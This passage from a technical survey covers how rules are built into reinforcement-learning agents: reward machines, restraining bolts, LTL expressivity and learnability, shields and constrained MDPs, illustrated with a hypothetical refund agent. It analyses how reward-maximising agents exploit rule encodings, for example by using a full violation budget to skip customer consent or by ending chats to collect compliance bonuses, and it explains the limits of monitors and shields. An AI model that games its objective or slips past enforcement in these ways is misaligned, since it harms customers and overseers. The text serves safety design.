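The last tests used a simulated running robot with six joints. In the first task, the robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. The agent with counterfactual experiences averaged nine laps and the one with decomposition about six, while the baseline did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million training steps. The second task, reaching a distant point through a chain of intermediate ones, was designed to favour decomposition. The agent with decomposition finished in under 90 steps, while the one with counterfactual experiences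 took 120 in some runs and was unreliable.

These results support the idea that agents need less experience to learn when they can see the structure of the reward, though each step takes more computation. They are weaker evidence about whether agents obey rules, because the experiments measured reward, and the researchers wrote machines whose events the program could detect without error.

### Restraining bolts

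Designers don't need to write a reward machine by hand when the rule already exists as a formula. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) takes its title from a science-fiction device that owners attach to a droid to limit its actions. The paper's restraining bolt is a set of formulas, each with a reward attached, written in LTLf or the more expressive linear dynamic logic. According to Adalat and Belardinelli's summary, the method translates each formula into an automaton and combines the automata with the agent's MDP, as in the product construction.

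The new element was separating the agent from the authority that restrains it. Each describes the world with its own features. The refund agent might work with messages and order numbers, while the shop's compliance department writes its rules in terms of a payment ledger and a consent log. The department doesn't have to know how the agent represents a conversation.

De Giacomo and colleagues show that under general circumstances the agent can learn to conform to the bolt "as much as possible". Because the bolt works through rewards, the agent may still break a rule if doing so earns more reward overall. How the rule is built into the reward makes a surprising difference. The table compares three ways of rewarding the confirmation rule, all with a discount factor of 0.9.

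| How the rule enters the reward | Refund at once | Ask, then refund | Best run without a refund | Asking first wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty p for a violation | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0 | p > 0.1 |
| Bonus b at the end of a compliant run | 1 | 0.9 + 0.9b | b | 0.11 < b < 9 |
| Bonus b at every step with the rule still intact | 1 | 0.9 + 1.9b | 10b | 0.053 < b < 0.11 |

A bonus can be too large as well as too small. An agent that never refunds satisfies the rule vacuously, so a large enough bonus gives it an incentive to close the chat at once (second row) or keep the customer talking forever (third row). The third row uses the simplest translation, in which the machine gives the bonus whenever its automaton is in an accepting state, such as Waiting. According to Adalat and Belardinelli, De Giacomo and co-authors later merged the separate automata into one machine that supports the four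 monitoring verdicts. A designer can then subtract p from the reward when the verdict becomes "violated for good", which gives the first row.

*Preemptive restraining bolts* (2023) presents a later variant that uses a logic whose formulas refer to the past. To evaluate such a formula, a program needs only the current propositions and the previous values of the formula's parts. For the rule "if the agent refunds now, the customer has confirmed at some point", the program stores one bit, which records whether the customer has confirmed.

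### Counts, degrees and deadlines

A reward machine has the same limits as plain LTL on counts, degrees and deadlines. Several extensions add memory to the machine and keep the product construction.

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters that the machine can raise or lower, though never below zero. A transition can depend on whether a counter is zero. This handles the customer who confirms three refunds at once. Each confirmation raises the counter by one, each refund lowers it by one, and a refund at zero is a violation. In their example, which no ordinary reward machine can express, the agent must observe one symbol N times, then a second symbol once, then a third exactly N times, with N varying between runs. The counter values become part of the agent's state, so the researchers limit the length of runs to keep the state space finite. They report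 that agents with counters needed less experience and completed more tasks than agents using competing methods.

To handle propositions that can be true to a degree, Adalat and Belardinelli add registers to the reward machine. The registers store values between 0 and 1 from their version of LTLf, such as the lowest value a proposition has had so far. They compared this quantitative monitor with a true-or-false monitor and with the hand-written reward in 12 standard environments, from balancing a pole to small grid worlds about safety. On task completion averaged over training, the quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in 11 environments, but the hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in 9.

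The advantage over the true-or-false monitor was sometimes large, as in a task that involved swinging up a two-link pendulum (95% against 5%), but often only a point or two. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that the hand-written rewards sometimes used information that the agent could not observe. They also found that how much a quantitative measure helps depends on how it is defined. In grid worlds, for example, a simple distance ignores obstacles. For the refund agent, a graded proposition suits "the refund is close to the agreed amount" better than "the customer has consented", where a value of 0.6 would be hard to interpret.

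A reward machine needs clocks to track deadlines. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a machine that starts a new clock whenever an event creates an obligation with a time limit. If a rule requires a receipt within 24 hours after every refund, three refunds in one afternoon would start three clocks. The machine keeps the clocks in a list, which becomes part of the agent's state.

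The agent earns a reward of r for each step that the machine spends entirely in accepting states. The discount factor is 1 − r, so a run that stays in accepting states throughout earns r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In practice, the list of obligations has limited room (50 entries in their tests), and the machine treats any obligation that doesn't fit as a failure.

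The experiments simulated a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. The easier task was to visit two regions in order while staying within safe bounds. The harder one added a return to the centre within 30 steps after each visit. The agent with the machine was compared with agents that received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, and with one that used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember. On the easier task, the agent with the machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the others kept up in only one environment. On the harder task, the others did much worse, while the agent with the machine remained optimal or close to it.

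The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of explicit memory from that of the reward, because the comparison agents also trained on a different reward, the margin by which the run satisfied the formula.

### Machines that are too strict, and machines that agents learn

A badly written machine can be stricter than the rule it is meant to express. If the refund machine rewards only the sequence "look up the order, state the amount, ask, refund", it penalises a good conversation in which the customer states the amount and agrees to it before the look-up. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with crafting tasks in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*. In one task, the agent could build a bridge from wood and iron or from wood and grass. A machine built from a single plan accepts only one of these combinations, even if the materials for the other are closer.

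They built a machine from all the plans that reach the goal and proved that its optimal policies are at least as good as those from any single plan. In their tests on three tasks, with ten maps each, the agent earned more reward with this machine than with a single-plan machine, but it learned more slowly. On one map, an agent with a machine for the wrong plan had not completed the task after 10 million training steps. The confirmation machine above is also permissive, because it constrains only the order of two events.

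The labelling function also takes work to write. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace it with formulas on the machine's transitions that test the raw observation directly. They report the same results as existing reward-machine methods and better ones than the baseline learners. This approach suits a condition like "the amount exceeds 100 dollars", but not "the customer has agreed", unless something has already turned the customer's words into a variable that a formula can test.

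*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) presents a method for learning both the labelling function and the automaton. A neural network predicts which symbol each observation represents, and a table of probabilities determines how the machine moves between states. Training adjusts both until the machine predicts the rewards the agent received. The agent then uses the machine's state as its memory.

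In navigation tasks, with either coordinates or images as input, this approach generally outperformed recurrent networks over five runs per task. The advantage was largest when the task included something the agent must always avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate negative reward for each violation. Giving the machine 5 or 30 states made little difference. However, they supplied the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is often unknown in practice.

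Someone must still state the rule when the machine is learned this way, because the learner reconstructs only the distinctions that the rewards already make. If the shop rewards only a correct final database, confirmed and unconfirmed refunds earn the same reward, and the data gives no basis for separating Waiting from Cleared.

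## What the languages can express and what can be learned from them

A rule can fail as a training objective because the language cannot express it, or because no finite amount of experience can guarantee that the agent has learned to follow it, even when the language expresses it exactly.

### A task that no Markovian reward can state

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and co-authors proved limits on Markovian rewards for three forms of task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists these as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of traces of fixed length. The example below is about ranking policies. It is a variant of one in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which adapted it from Abel and co-authors.

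Suppose online and in-store customers take turns contacting the refund agent, and either kind is equally likely to come first. The agent pays each refund by card or by voucher. The shop doesn't mind which, as long as both groups get the same one. So "card for everyone" and "vouchers for everyone" should rank equally, and both should rank above the two policies that treat the groups differently.

If the state records only the kind of customer, a Markovian reward assigns one number to each combination of customer and payment method. Each kind of customer accounts for half of the expected discounted steps, so a policy's value is proportional to the sum of the numbers for the two combinations it uses. "Card for everyone" has to beat "card online, vouchers in store", so an in-store card payment must have a higher reward than an in-store voucher. But "vouchers for everyone" also has to beat "vouchers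 online, card in store", which requires the opposite, so no choice of numbers satisfies both requirements.

A reward machine can solve the problem by storing only the last payment method and giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats it. In LTL, the rule is G card ∨ G voucher.

In another of Abel and co-authors' counterexamples, two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same traces, so memory doesn't help, and no reward machine or LTL formula can rank one above the other. If a shop cares how its agent would treat a kind of customer who never turns up, it has to create such a customer in a test.

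Abel and co-authors also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a task has a Markovian reward and construct one if it does. The algorithms assume a finite environment that the designer knows precisely.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They define an objective as a ranking of all the policies in an environment, with ties allowed. An LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies it, and a reward machine ranks them by expected discounted reward. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

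They compared how each formalism can rank policies, not only which best policy it can pick out, because training often fails to find the best policy and the order of the imperfect ones matters too.

By this standard, LTL and reward machines can each state a task that the other cannot. For example, LTL can state a simple rule that something must never happen, and a reward machine cannot. Suppose a refund agent runs forever and, at each step, issues an unconfirmed refund with probability α. The table compares the LTL formula for "no unconfirmed refund, ever" with a reward machine that uses a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 1 for every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

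| α | Probability that an endless run has no violation | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 9.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the formula, the perfect agent comes first and all the others tie for last, since even a tiny α eventually leads to a violation. No reward machine can reproduce that ranking, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible, and a very small change in α therefore changes the expected reward only slightly. So if all agents with α above 0 had the same value, the agent with α = 0 would have that value too.

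LTL may not give the better ranking here. The formula gives the same rank to an agent that breaks the rule once in 10,000 steps and one that breaks it every time, but most shops would much prefer the first.

Reward machines can also express some preferences that a temporal logic formula cannot. Suppose the shop prefers card refunds to vouchers and vouchers to refusals, and three agents each always do one of these things. In a deterministic environment, each agent produces a single trace, and a formula is either true or false on it, so the formula can sort the three agents into at most two ranks. A reward machine can rank all three by giving rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and so can an ordinary Markovian reward.

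Another formalism, which rewards the long-run average per step without discounting, reproduces the "never" ranking in the table. But the average is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, so one unconfirmed refund followed by endless good conduct does not lower it. Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that LTL and reward machines can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise them in general.

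LTL and reward machines also cannot express some compliance thresholds, such as when a shop wants at least 95% of conversations to comply and gives no credit for doing better. Subramani and colleagues prove this for formalisms that, like these two, score each trace and average the scores.

This is arguably no loss. If only finitely many traces are possible and the shop judges policies only by the traces they produce, then by a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a ranking that no average of scores can express violates an axiom of rational preference. The shop above is indifferent between an agent that complies 96% of the time and one that always complies. If it sends 2% of its customers to a third agent that never complies, the overall figures become 94% and 98%, and the shop now clearly prefers the second option. Adding the same third agent to both options has changed the shop's preference,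 which violates the axiom of independence. Still, companies do set targets like this, and they may have reasons that the axioms don't cover.

The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone, ignoring the history. If the state is the contents of the database, a stationary policy cannot ask once and then refund, because asking doesn't change the database. It can only do the same thing every time or choose at random. So the comparison leaves out the behaviour that the confirmation rule requires, unless the state also includes the machine's state or the transcript.

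Subramani and colleagues point out that every "cannot express" result for stationary policies also holds for history-dependent policies, because ranking the larger set also ranks the stationary policies within it. But some "can express" results fail. For example, a ranking based on how often each transition occurs can reproduce any reward machine's ranking of stationary policies, though not every such ranking of history-dependent policies, because a reward machine can also distinguish the order of events.

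### Why "always" comes without a guarantee

The table also shows why learning is hard. To follow the formula's ranking, a learner has to tell α = 0 from α = 0.0001, and finite data may not allow this. When α is 0.0001, the chance of seeing no violation is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, in 1,000 steps and about 37% in 10,000 steps. In an endless run it is zero. So a clean test of 1,000 steps does little to distinguish a perfect agent from one that is certain to fail eventually.

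*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves this formally, using the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and may not depend on the environment's transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

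The theorem is that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps H, whatever happens later. The formula a ∧ Xa is finitary with H = 2. "Always a" is not finitary, because a violation can come at any time, and neither is "eventually a". Neither refund rule is finitary over endless runs. The confirmation rule is a safety property, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps, but it still isn't finitary because compliance may never be certain.

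The proof uses pairs of environments that a learner cannot tell apart in time. In a simplified refund version, the agent has two payment tools and must never charge a customer by mistake. One tool is sound, and the other makes a wrong charge with probability p per call. The agent doesn't know which is which. Until it sees a wrong charge, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong at least half the time in one of the two possible environments. The chance of seeing no wrong charge in N calls is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the overall chance of failure is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this below δ requires

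N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is about 16,000 calls when p = 0.0001 and about 1.6 million when p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of calls is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues show that the same bound applies to every formula that isn't finitary.

They also ran existing learning algorithms on an environment of this kind, with the goal "eventually reach the good state" and p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a near-optimal policy reliably. This fits the theorem, though the environment was built to be hard. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all environments, but an agent may still learn well in a particular one.

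### Weaker promises and stronger assumptions

The most direct solution is to use only finitary rules, such as "no unconfirmed refund in the next 100 steps." Yang and colleagues prove that such rules are learnable by turning them into ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps. A rule like this needs a hundred terms in plain LTL, so researchers have designed more compact languages for such rules.

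Another reply is to assume that the environment's nonzero transition probabilities never fall below some minimum. Yang and colleagues cite a method by Brázdil and co-authors that gives a guarantee if the designer states this minimum. If it is 1% per step, a fault that could occur at every step has a probability of at most about 0.00004 of not appearing in 1,000 steps. The assumption may be reasonable for a machine with a few known faults, but it is hard to defend for a chat window in which customers can type anything.

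A designer can also accept whatever accuracy the data allow. An algorithm by Ashok and co-authors runs within a time budget and returns a policy and its ε. In the worst case, ε is 1 and the policy has no guarantee.

The remaining option is to replace the formula with a similar objective that gives less weight to the distant future. Researchers were already doing this for a different reason. They wanted to train agents on LTL formulas with ordinary learning algorithms, which need a reward.

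### Turning endless formulas into rewards

In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues credit Sadigh and co-authors with the first attempt, in 2014. Sadigh and co-authors translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of "bad" and "good" transitions. It accepts an endless run if, for some pair, the bad transitions eventually stop and the good ones keep recurring. They gave the agent a penalty for each bad transition and a positive reward for each good one. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then every reward-maximising policy does so too, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1.

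Hahn and colleagues show that this method can miss the best policy. Acceptance depends on whether good transitions go on forever, while the reward also depends on how frequent they are. They compare a steady policy that always makes a good transition every ten steps with a gamble that has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. The steady policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the gamble only with probability 0.5. But if each good transition earns 1, the steady policy averages 0.1 per step and the gamble 0.5. A larger penalty for bad transitions makes no difference if the losing half of the gamble contains none, and a discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help either.

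The replacement has two parts. The first is a different automaton, the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no bad transitions and accepts a run if the good ones keep recurring. A fully deterministic Büchi automaton cannot handle some LTL formulas, such as FG¬ad ("from some point on, the agent never sends advertising again"), because nothing in the trace marks when the last advert has gone out. The limit-deterministic version lets the agent guess at some step that the advertising has ended, and from then on the automaton is deterministic. If another advert follows, the run can no longer be accepted.

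The second part is a reward that ignores frequency. Each good transition has a small chance, say 1%, of ending the run and giving the agent an undiscounted reward of 1. The steady policy keeps making good transitions until it gets this reward, so its expected reward is 1, while the gamble's is 0.5. The ranking is now correct, but the reward comes late, after about 1,000 steps on average for the steady policy. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, identify this delay as the main drawback and shape the reward so that it arrives earlier. They show that the result is equivalent to a discounted reward with a biased discount.

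The newer automata have since become common. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses limit-deterministic automata because turning the Rabin condition into a reward is "difficult, if not impossible". *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a broader class of Büchi automata and trains on average reward for tasks that never end.

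The learnability theorem still applies to all of this. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a 2020 method by Bozkurt, Wang and co-authors that uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ₁ and discounts the future by γ₁. In any other state, it earns nothing and discounts by γ₂. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, the steady policy is worth about 0.92 and the gamble 0.5, which is the desired ranking. But if the steady policy reached an accepting state only once in 10,000 steps, it would be worth less than 0.02, and the gamble would again be worth more. The discount factors have to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown environment.

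For any fixed discount factors, though, this objective is learnable. Yang and colleagues prove in the same paper that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, which means that for any tolerance, two traces that agree for long enough get scores within that tolerance of each other. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. For example, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. Geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps, is also uniformly continuous.

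The guarantee here is weaker because it requires the number of samples to be finite but no longer polynomial. The proof treats every possible history up to the cut-off as a separate state, which would be impractical. The objective is also limited in what it can demand. A discounted reward machine is learnable because late events barely count, so an unconfirmed refund at step 100, with a penalty of 1, lowers the total by less than 0.00003. LTL, unlike reward machines, can distinguish "never" from "almost never", but an agent cannot reliably tell the two apart from finite experience.

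### Runs that always end

If the shop cuts off each refund conversation after 50 steps, every LTLf rule is true or false by step 50, so it is effectively finitary and the theorem's positive half applies. The shop has to fix the limit in advance, because the learner has no value for H if all that is guaranteed is that every conversation ends at some point.

With a fixed limit, an agent with α = 0.0001 complies in 99.5% of conversations, which is close to perfect. The limit also removes LTL's advantage in expressive power. Without discounting, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at the end of each run that the formula's automaton accepts, so the expected reward is exactly the probability of compliance. The reward machine can also rank cards above vouchers and vouchers above refusals, which a single formula still can't do when nothing is random.

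The guarantee is of limited use for a language-model agent. The number of samples needed may grow with the number of states, which is astronomically large if each transcript is a state. The guarantee also allows an error of ε per conversation. At ε = 0.5%, a shop with 100,000 conversations a year would see about 500 violations. If the shop means "never, in any conversation", the relevant run is the whole deployment, and the problem with "always" returns in a milder form. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 100,000 contains a violation, the shop would need about 300,000 test conversations with no violations.

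The lower bound depends on the agent not knowing which of its actions can lead to the bad event. With the confirmation rule, the shop knows that the bad event is the agent's own call to the refund tool. A program that can tell whether the customer has confirmed can refuse that call without estimating any probabilities.

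## Shields and constrained reinforcement learning

A fixed penalty lets the agent break a rule whenever doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Researchers use two main alternatives. A shield removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on violations and raises the penalty during training until the agent stays within the limit.

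### Enforcing a rule by stopping the run

The simplest enforcement program watches a run and stops it just before the first violation. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises exactly which rules such a program can enforce and introduces automata for writing them down. In Basin and colleagues' (2012) summary of the result, such programs can enforce only safety properties of traces. For such a property, roughly speaking, the sequence of actions is enough to tell whether a run complies, and every beginning of a compliant run also complies.

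The confirmation rule meets both conditions. A monitor can track the automaton's state (Waiting, Cleared or Violated) and end the run before any action that would lead to Violated, so the agent has complied up to the point where it stopped.

The receipt rule fails the second condition. A run with a refund and then a receipt complies, but its beginning, with only the refund, does not. If the monitor stops the agent after the refund, the customer never gets a receipt. If the monitor lets the agent continue, there is never a point where stopping it would help, because the receipt could still come later. The same is true of liveness rules in general.

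A deadline turns the receipt rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it by blocking actions, because the rule is broken when time runs out. Later research on enforceability therefore distinguishes the actions a program can prevent from those it can only observe.

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. If it can hold back actions and insert new ones, it can delay a refund until the receipt is ready, then release both together. It could also send the receipt itself, but it would then be doing part of the agent's job.

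### Looking ahead

Sometimes the last chance to prevent a violation comes several steps earlier. Suppose the refund agent can put a hold on an account that it suspects of fraud. A hold blocks all payments, so the shop requires the agent to lift it within two steps:

G(hold → (X lift ∨ XX lift)).

The proposition *lift* is true when the agent successfully lifts the hold. If the lifting tool is down for the two steps after a hold, the agent breaks the rule whatever it does. Stopping the run would only leave the account frozen. The agent can reliably keep the rule only by not placing the hold.

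*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a five-step method for computing a shield with this kind of foresight before training begins.

1. Translate the rule into a safety automaton, which keeps track of how close the run is to a violation. For the hold rule, its states are No Hold, Two Left, One Left and Violated, where the numbers count the steps left to lift the hold.
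2. Write an abstract model of the environment. This is another automaton, and it describes which observations are possible after which actions. It needs no probabilities or rewards and can be very coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen. Here it states only that the lifting tool may be up or down at any step.
3. Combine the two automata into a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent who controls the environment. In each round, the opponent chooses the observation (tool up or tool down) and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches Violated.
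4. Compute the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does.
5. In every state of the winning region, allow exactly those actions that keep the game inside it.

The fourth step starts with all states and repeatedly removes those from which the opponent can force the game into a state already removed.

| Round | State removed | Reason |
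|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violated | The agent has already broken the rule. |
| 2 | One Left | The tool may be down, and the next state is then Violated. |
| 3 | Two Left | The tool may be down, and the next state is then One Left. |

The No Hold state stays in the winning region because the agent can always do something other than place a hold. The shield blocks every hold, even while the tool is working, because the tool may fail on the next step.

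A more informative model gives a more permissive shield. If the shop knows that an outage never lasts longer than one step, the agent can safely place a hold, because the tool will work on at least one of the next two steps. But if the tool works on the first step, the shield allows the agent only to lift the hold, because waiting would risk an outage on the second. A shield can make an agent meet a deadline by blocking every alternative. A monitor that only stops runs cannot do this.

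The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. If an outage does last two steps, the account stays frozen. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent automatically wins any game in which the environment does something the model excludes, so the shield guarantees nothing in that case.

They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if taking it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. In their example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres because the valve could not close again in time. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

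### Where the shield sits

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent decides and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent decides and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then picks the first safe one. If the refund agent ranks "refund now" above "ask for confirmation" and only the second is safe, the shield picks the second.

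The post-posed version suits a language-model agent better, because a program can check one proposed tool call but nobody can list every safe message in advance. It also works with an already trained agent, which doesn't need to be told about the shield.

Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP, as in the product construction for reward machines. This generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state.

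The original experiments were small. On two grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb or, on the larger grid, running into another moving agent. Computing the shields took at most two seconds, and only the robots without a shield received negative rewards. A simulated car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine has to surface but didn't change the agent's score. In the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy faster.

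These results show that a shield doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task. The researchers knew their simulated worlds, so the results don't show how hard it is to obtain the model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of the approach, and they argue that this need is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

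### Accepting a small risk

The first shield for the hold rule bans all holds, even if the tool almost never fails. If the tool is down on 1% of steps, independently of other steps, a hold gets stuck with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a risk that a shop may prefer to take.

Probabilistic shields use an MDP, including its transition probabilities, as their model. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the probability that each available action leads to a violation within the next k steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set margin, so at least one action always remains available.

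They calculate these probabilities during the run, for the situations that could come up next, rather than in advance for every possible state. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second at worst, though the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. In a comparable earlier study by Jansen and co-authors, preparing a shield in advance with a horizon of 10 took about six hours.

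A calculation with a finite horizon can miss a problem until it is too late to prevent it. If k is 1, the calculation ends before a hold can become overdue, so every hold looks safe.

Small risks also add up. If each hold carries a risk of 0.0001, 1,000 holds carry a total risk of about 10%, yet a shield that checks each hold separately allows them all. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields with this kind of margin do not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

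They also prove that a shield cannot always be both safe, meaning that it makes every policy comply, and maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that already complies. A classical shield has both properties when the shop tolerates no violations. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, however, there are environments in which no shield has both.

The proof uses two branches that never occur in the same run. In a refund version of it, the shop allows unconfirmed refunds in at most 5% of conversations, and students and business customers each make up 5% of its customers. An agent that skips confirmation for only one of these groups stays within the limit, but an agent that skips it for both reaches 10%. Suppose an agent tries to issue a student's refund without confirmation. The shield has access only to this conversation, so it cannot determine how the agent would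 treat a business customer. Blocking unconfirmed refunds for either group would interfere with an agent that complies, while allowing them for both would let an agent that skips confirmation for both groups exceed the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer several compromises:

- The optimistic shield calculates as if the agent took the safest actions in all other branches. It never interferes with a compliant policy, but it can let an unsafe one through.
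- The pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent took the riskiest actions in all other branches. It is safe, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a classical shield.
- A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Here it might allow unconfirmed refunds for students and block them for business customers, or the reverse.

Saturated shields always exist, but there are usually many. Heck and colleagues approximate one by going through recorded decisions in turn and allowing each if the shield remains safe. The result depends on the order of the records. In the refund example, which group appears first in the log could determine whether students or business customers lose the protection of the confirmation rule.

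Their experiments used small grid worlds and a power-management problem. The table shows three cases in which the agent had learned to maximise reward without regard for safety. Each shield cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The last column gives results for a shield built from recorded decisions.

| Environment | Limit | No shield | Classical shield | Shield with a margin | Built from records |
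|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, nearly all | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24% | 0%, 21% | 24%, nearly all | 20%, 66% |

The shield with a margin often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield at all, but in a few cases it was both safe and more permissive than the new shields. The new shields also need the exact transition probabilities, which can be known for a grid with slippery cells but not for a chat with customers.

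### Rules that change during a run

A shop may add a rule while its agent is at work, and a shield computed for the old rules won't cover the new one. Preparing a shield for every combination of rules is rarely practical, because n rules have 2ⁿ combinations. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) prepare one shield for each rule and combine the shields while the agent runs.

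If a combined shield simply keeps the actions that every shield allows, the agent can be left with none. Suppose the lifting tool now always works, but the shop adds the rule that the agent may lift a hold only after a manager approves the lifting. The shield for the two-step deadline allows a hold because the agent can lift it in time. The shield for the approval rule also allows it because placing a hold needs no approval. But if the manager doesn't answer within two steps, the first shield allows only lifting the hold and the second forbids it, so the agent has no action left. The method by Corsi and colleagues also removes such dead ends and the actions that could lead to them, so the combined shield blocks a hold unless the manager has already approved lifting it.

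They tested the method on a simulated robot that could see only nearby obstacles, so each new obstacle it saw added a rule. The coarsest grid had 400 possible rules, so covering every combination in advance would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. Preparing the individual shields took three to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch.

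When the shield changes, the run may already be in a state from which the new shield has no safe action. For example, a customer's account might be on hold when the approval rule takes effect. Corsi and colleagues keep the robot's old shield in place until the new one can take over, and they treat everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle. This guarantees that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, though it sometimes got stuck. In the shop, the same approach would let the agent finish the open hold under the old rules.

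### A limit on the average

A constrained MDP adds a cost function and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. The agent maximises its expected reward among the policies whose expected total cost is at most d. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference.

For the refund agent, let an unconfirmed refund cost 1 and everything else cost 0, and let the shop set a limit of 5%. With the discount factor of 0.9, refunding at once is worth 1 and asking first is worth 0.9. An agent that skips the question with probability q has

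- expected reward 0.9 + 0.1q
- expected cost q

The reward rises with q, so the best policy within the limit skips the question in exactly 5% of conversations, for an average reward of 0.905. A shield that blocks unconfirmed refunds gives an average reward of 0.9 with no violations. In 100,000 conversations, the constrained agent would issue 5,000 refunds without consent for an average gain of 0.005 per conversation. An optimal agent uses the full 5%, even if the shop meant it as a tolerance for mistakes.

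The constraint also doesn't determine which customers the agent fails to ask. Suppose one customer in ten needs three steps to confirm, so asking them first is worth only 0.729, and the agent can recognise these customers. Skipping the question then gains 0.271 with a slow customer and 0.1 with any other, so the optimal agent asks all the quick customers and skips the question with half of the slow ones. The slow customers may well be slow because they have doubts about the refund.

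### Finding the right penalty

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with an adjustable penalty. It subtracts λ × (expected cost − d) from the expected reward, where λ is a multiplier that is never negative. In the example with equally quick customers, the agent maximises

0.9 + 0.1q − λ(q − 0.05) = 0.9 + 0.05λ + (0.1 − λ)q.

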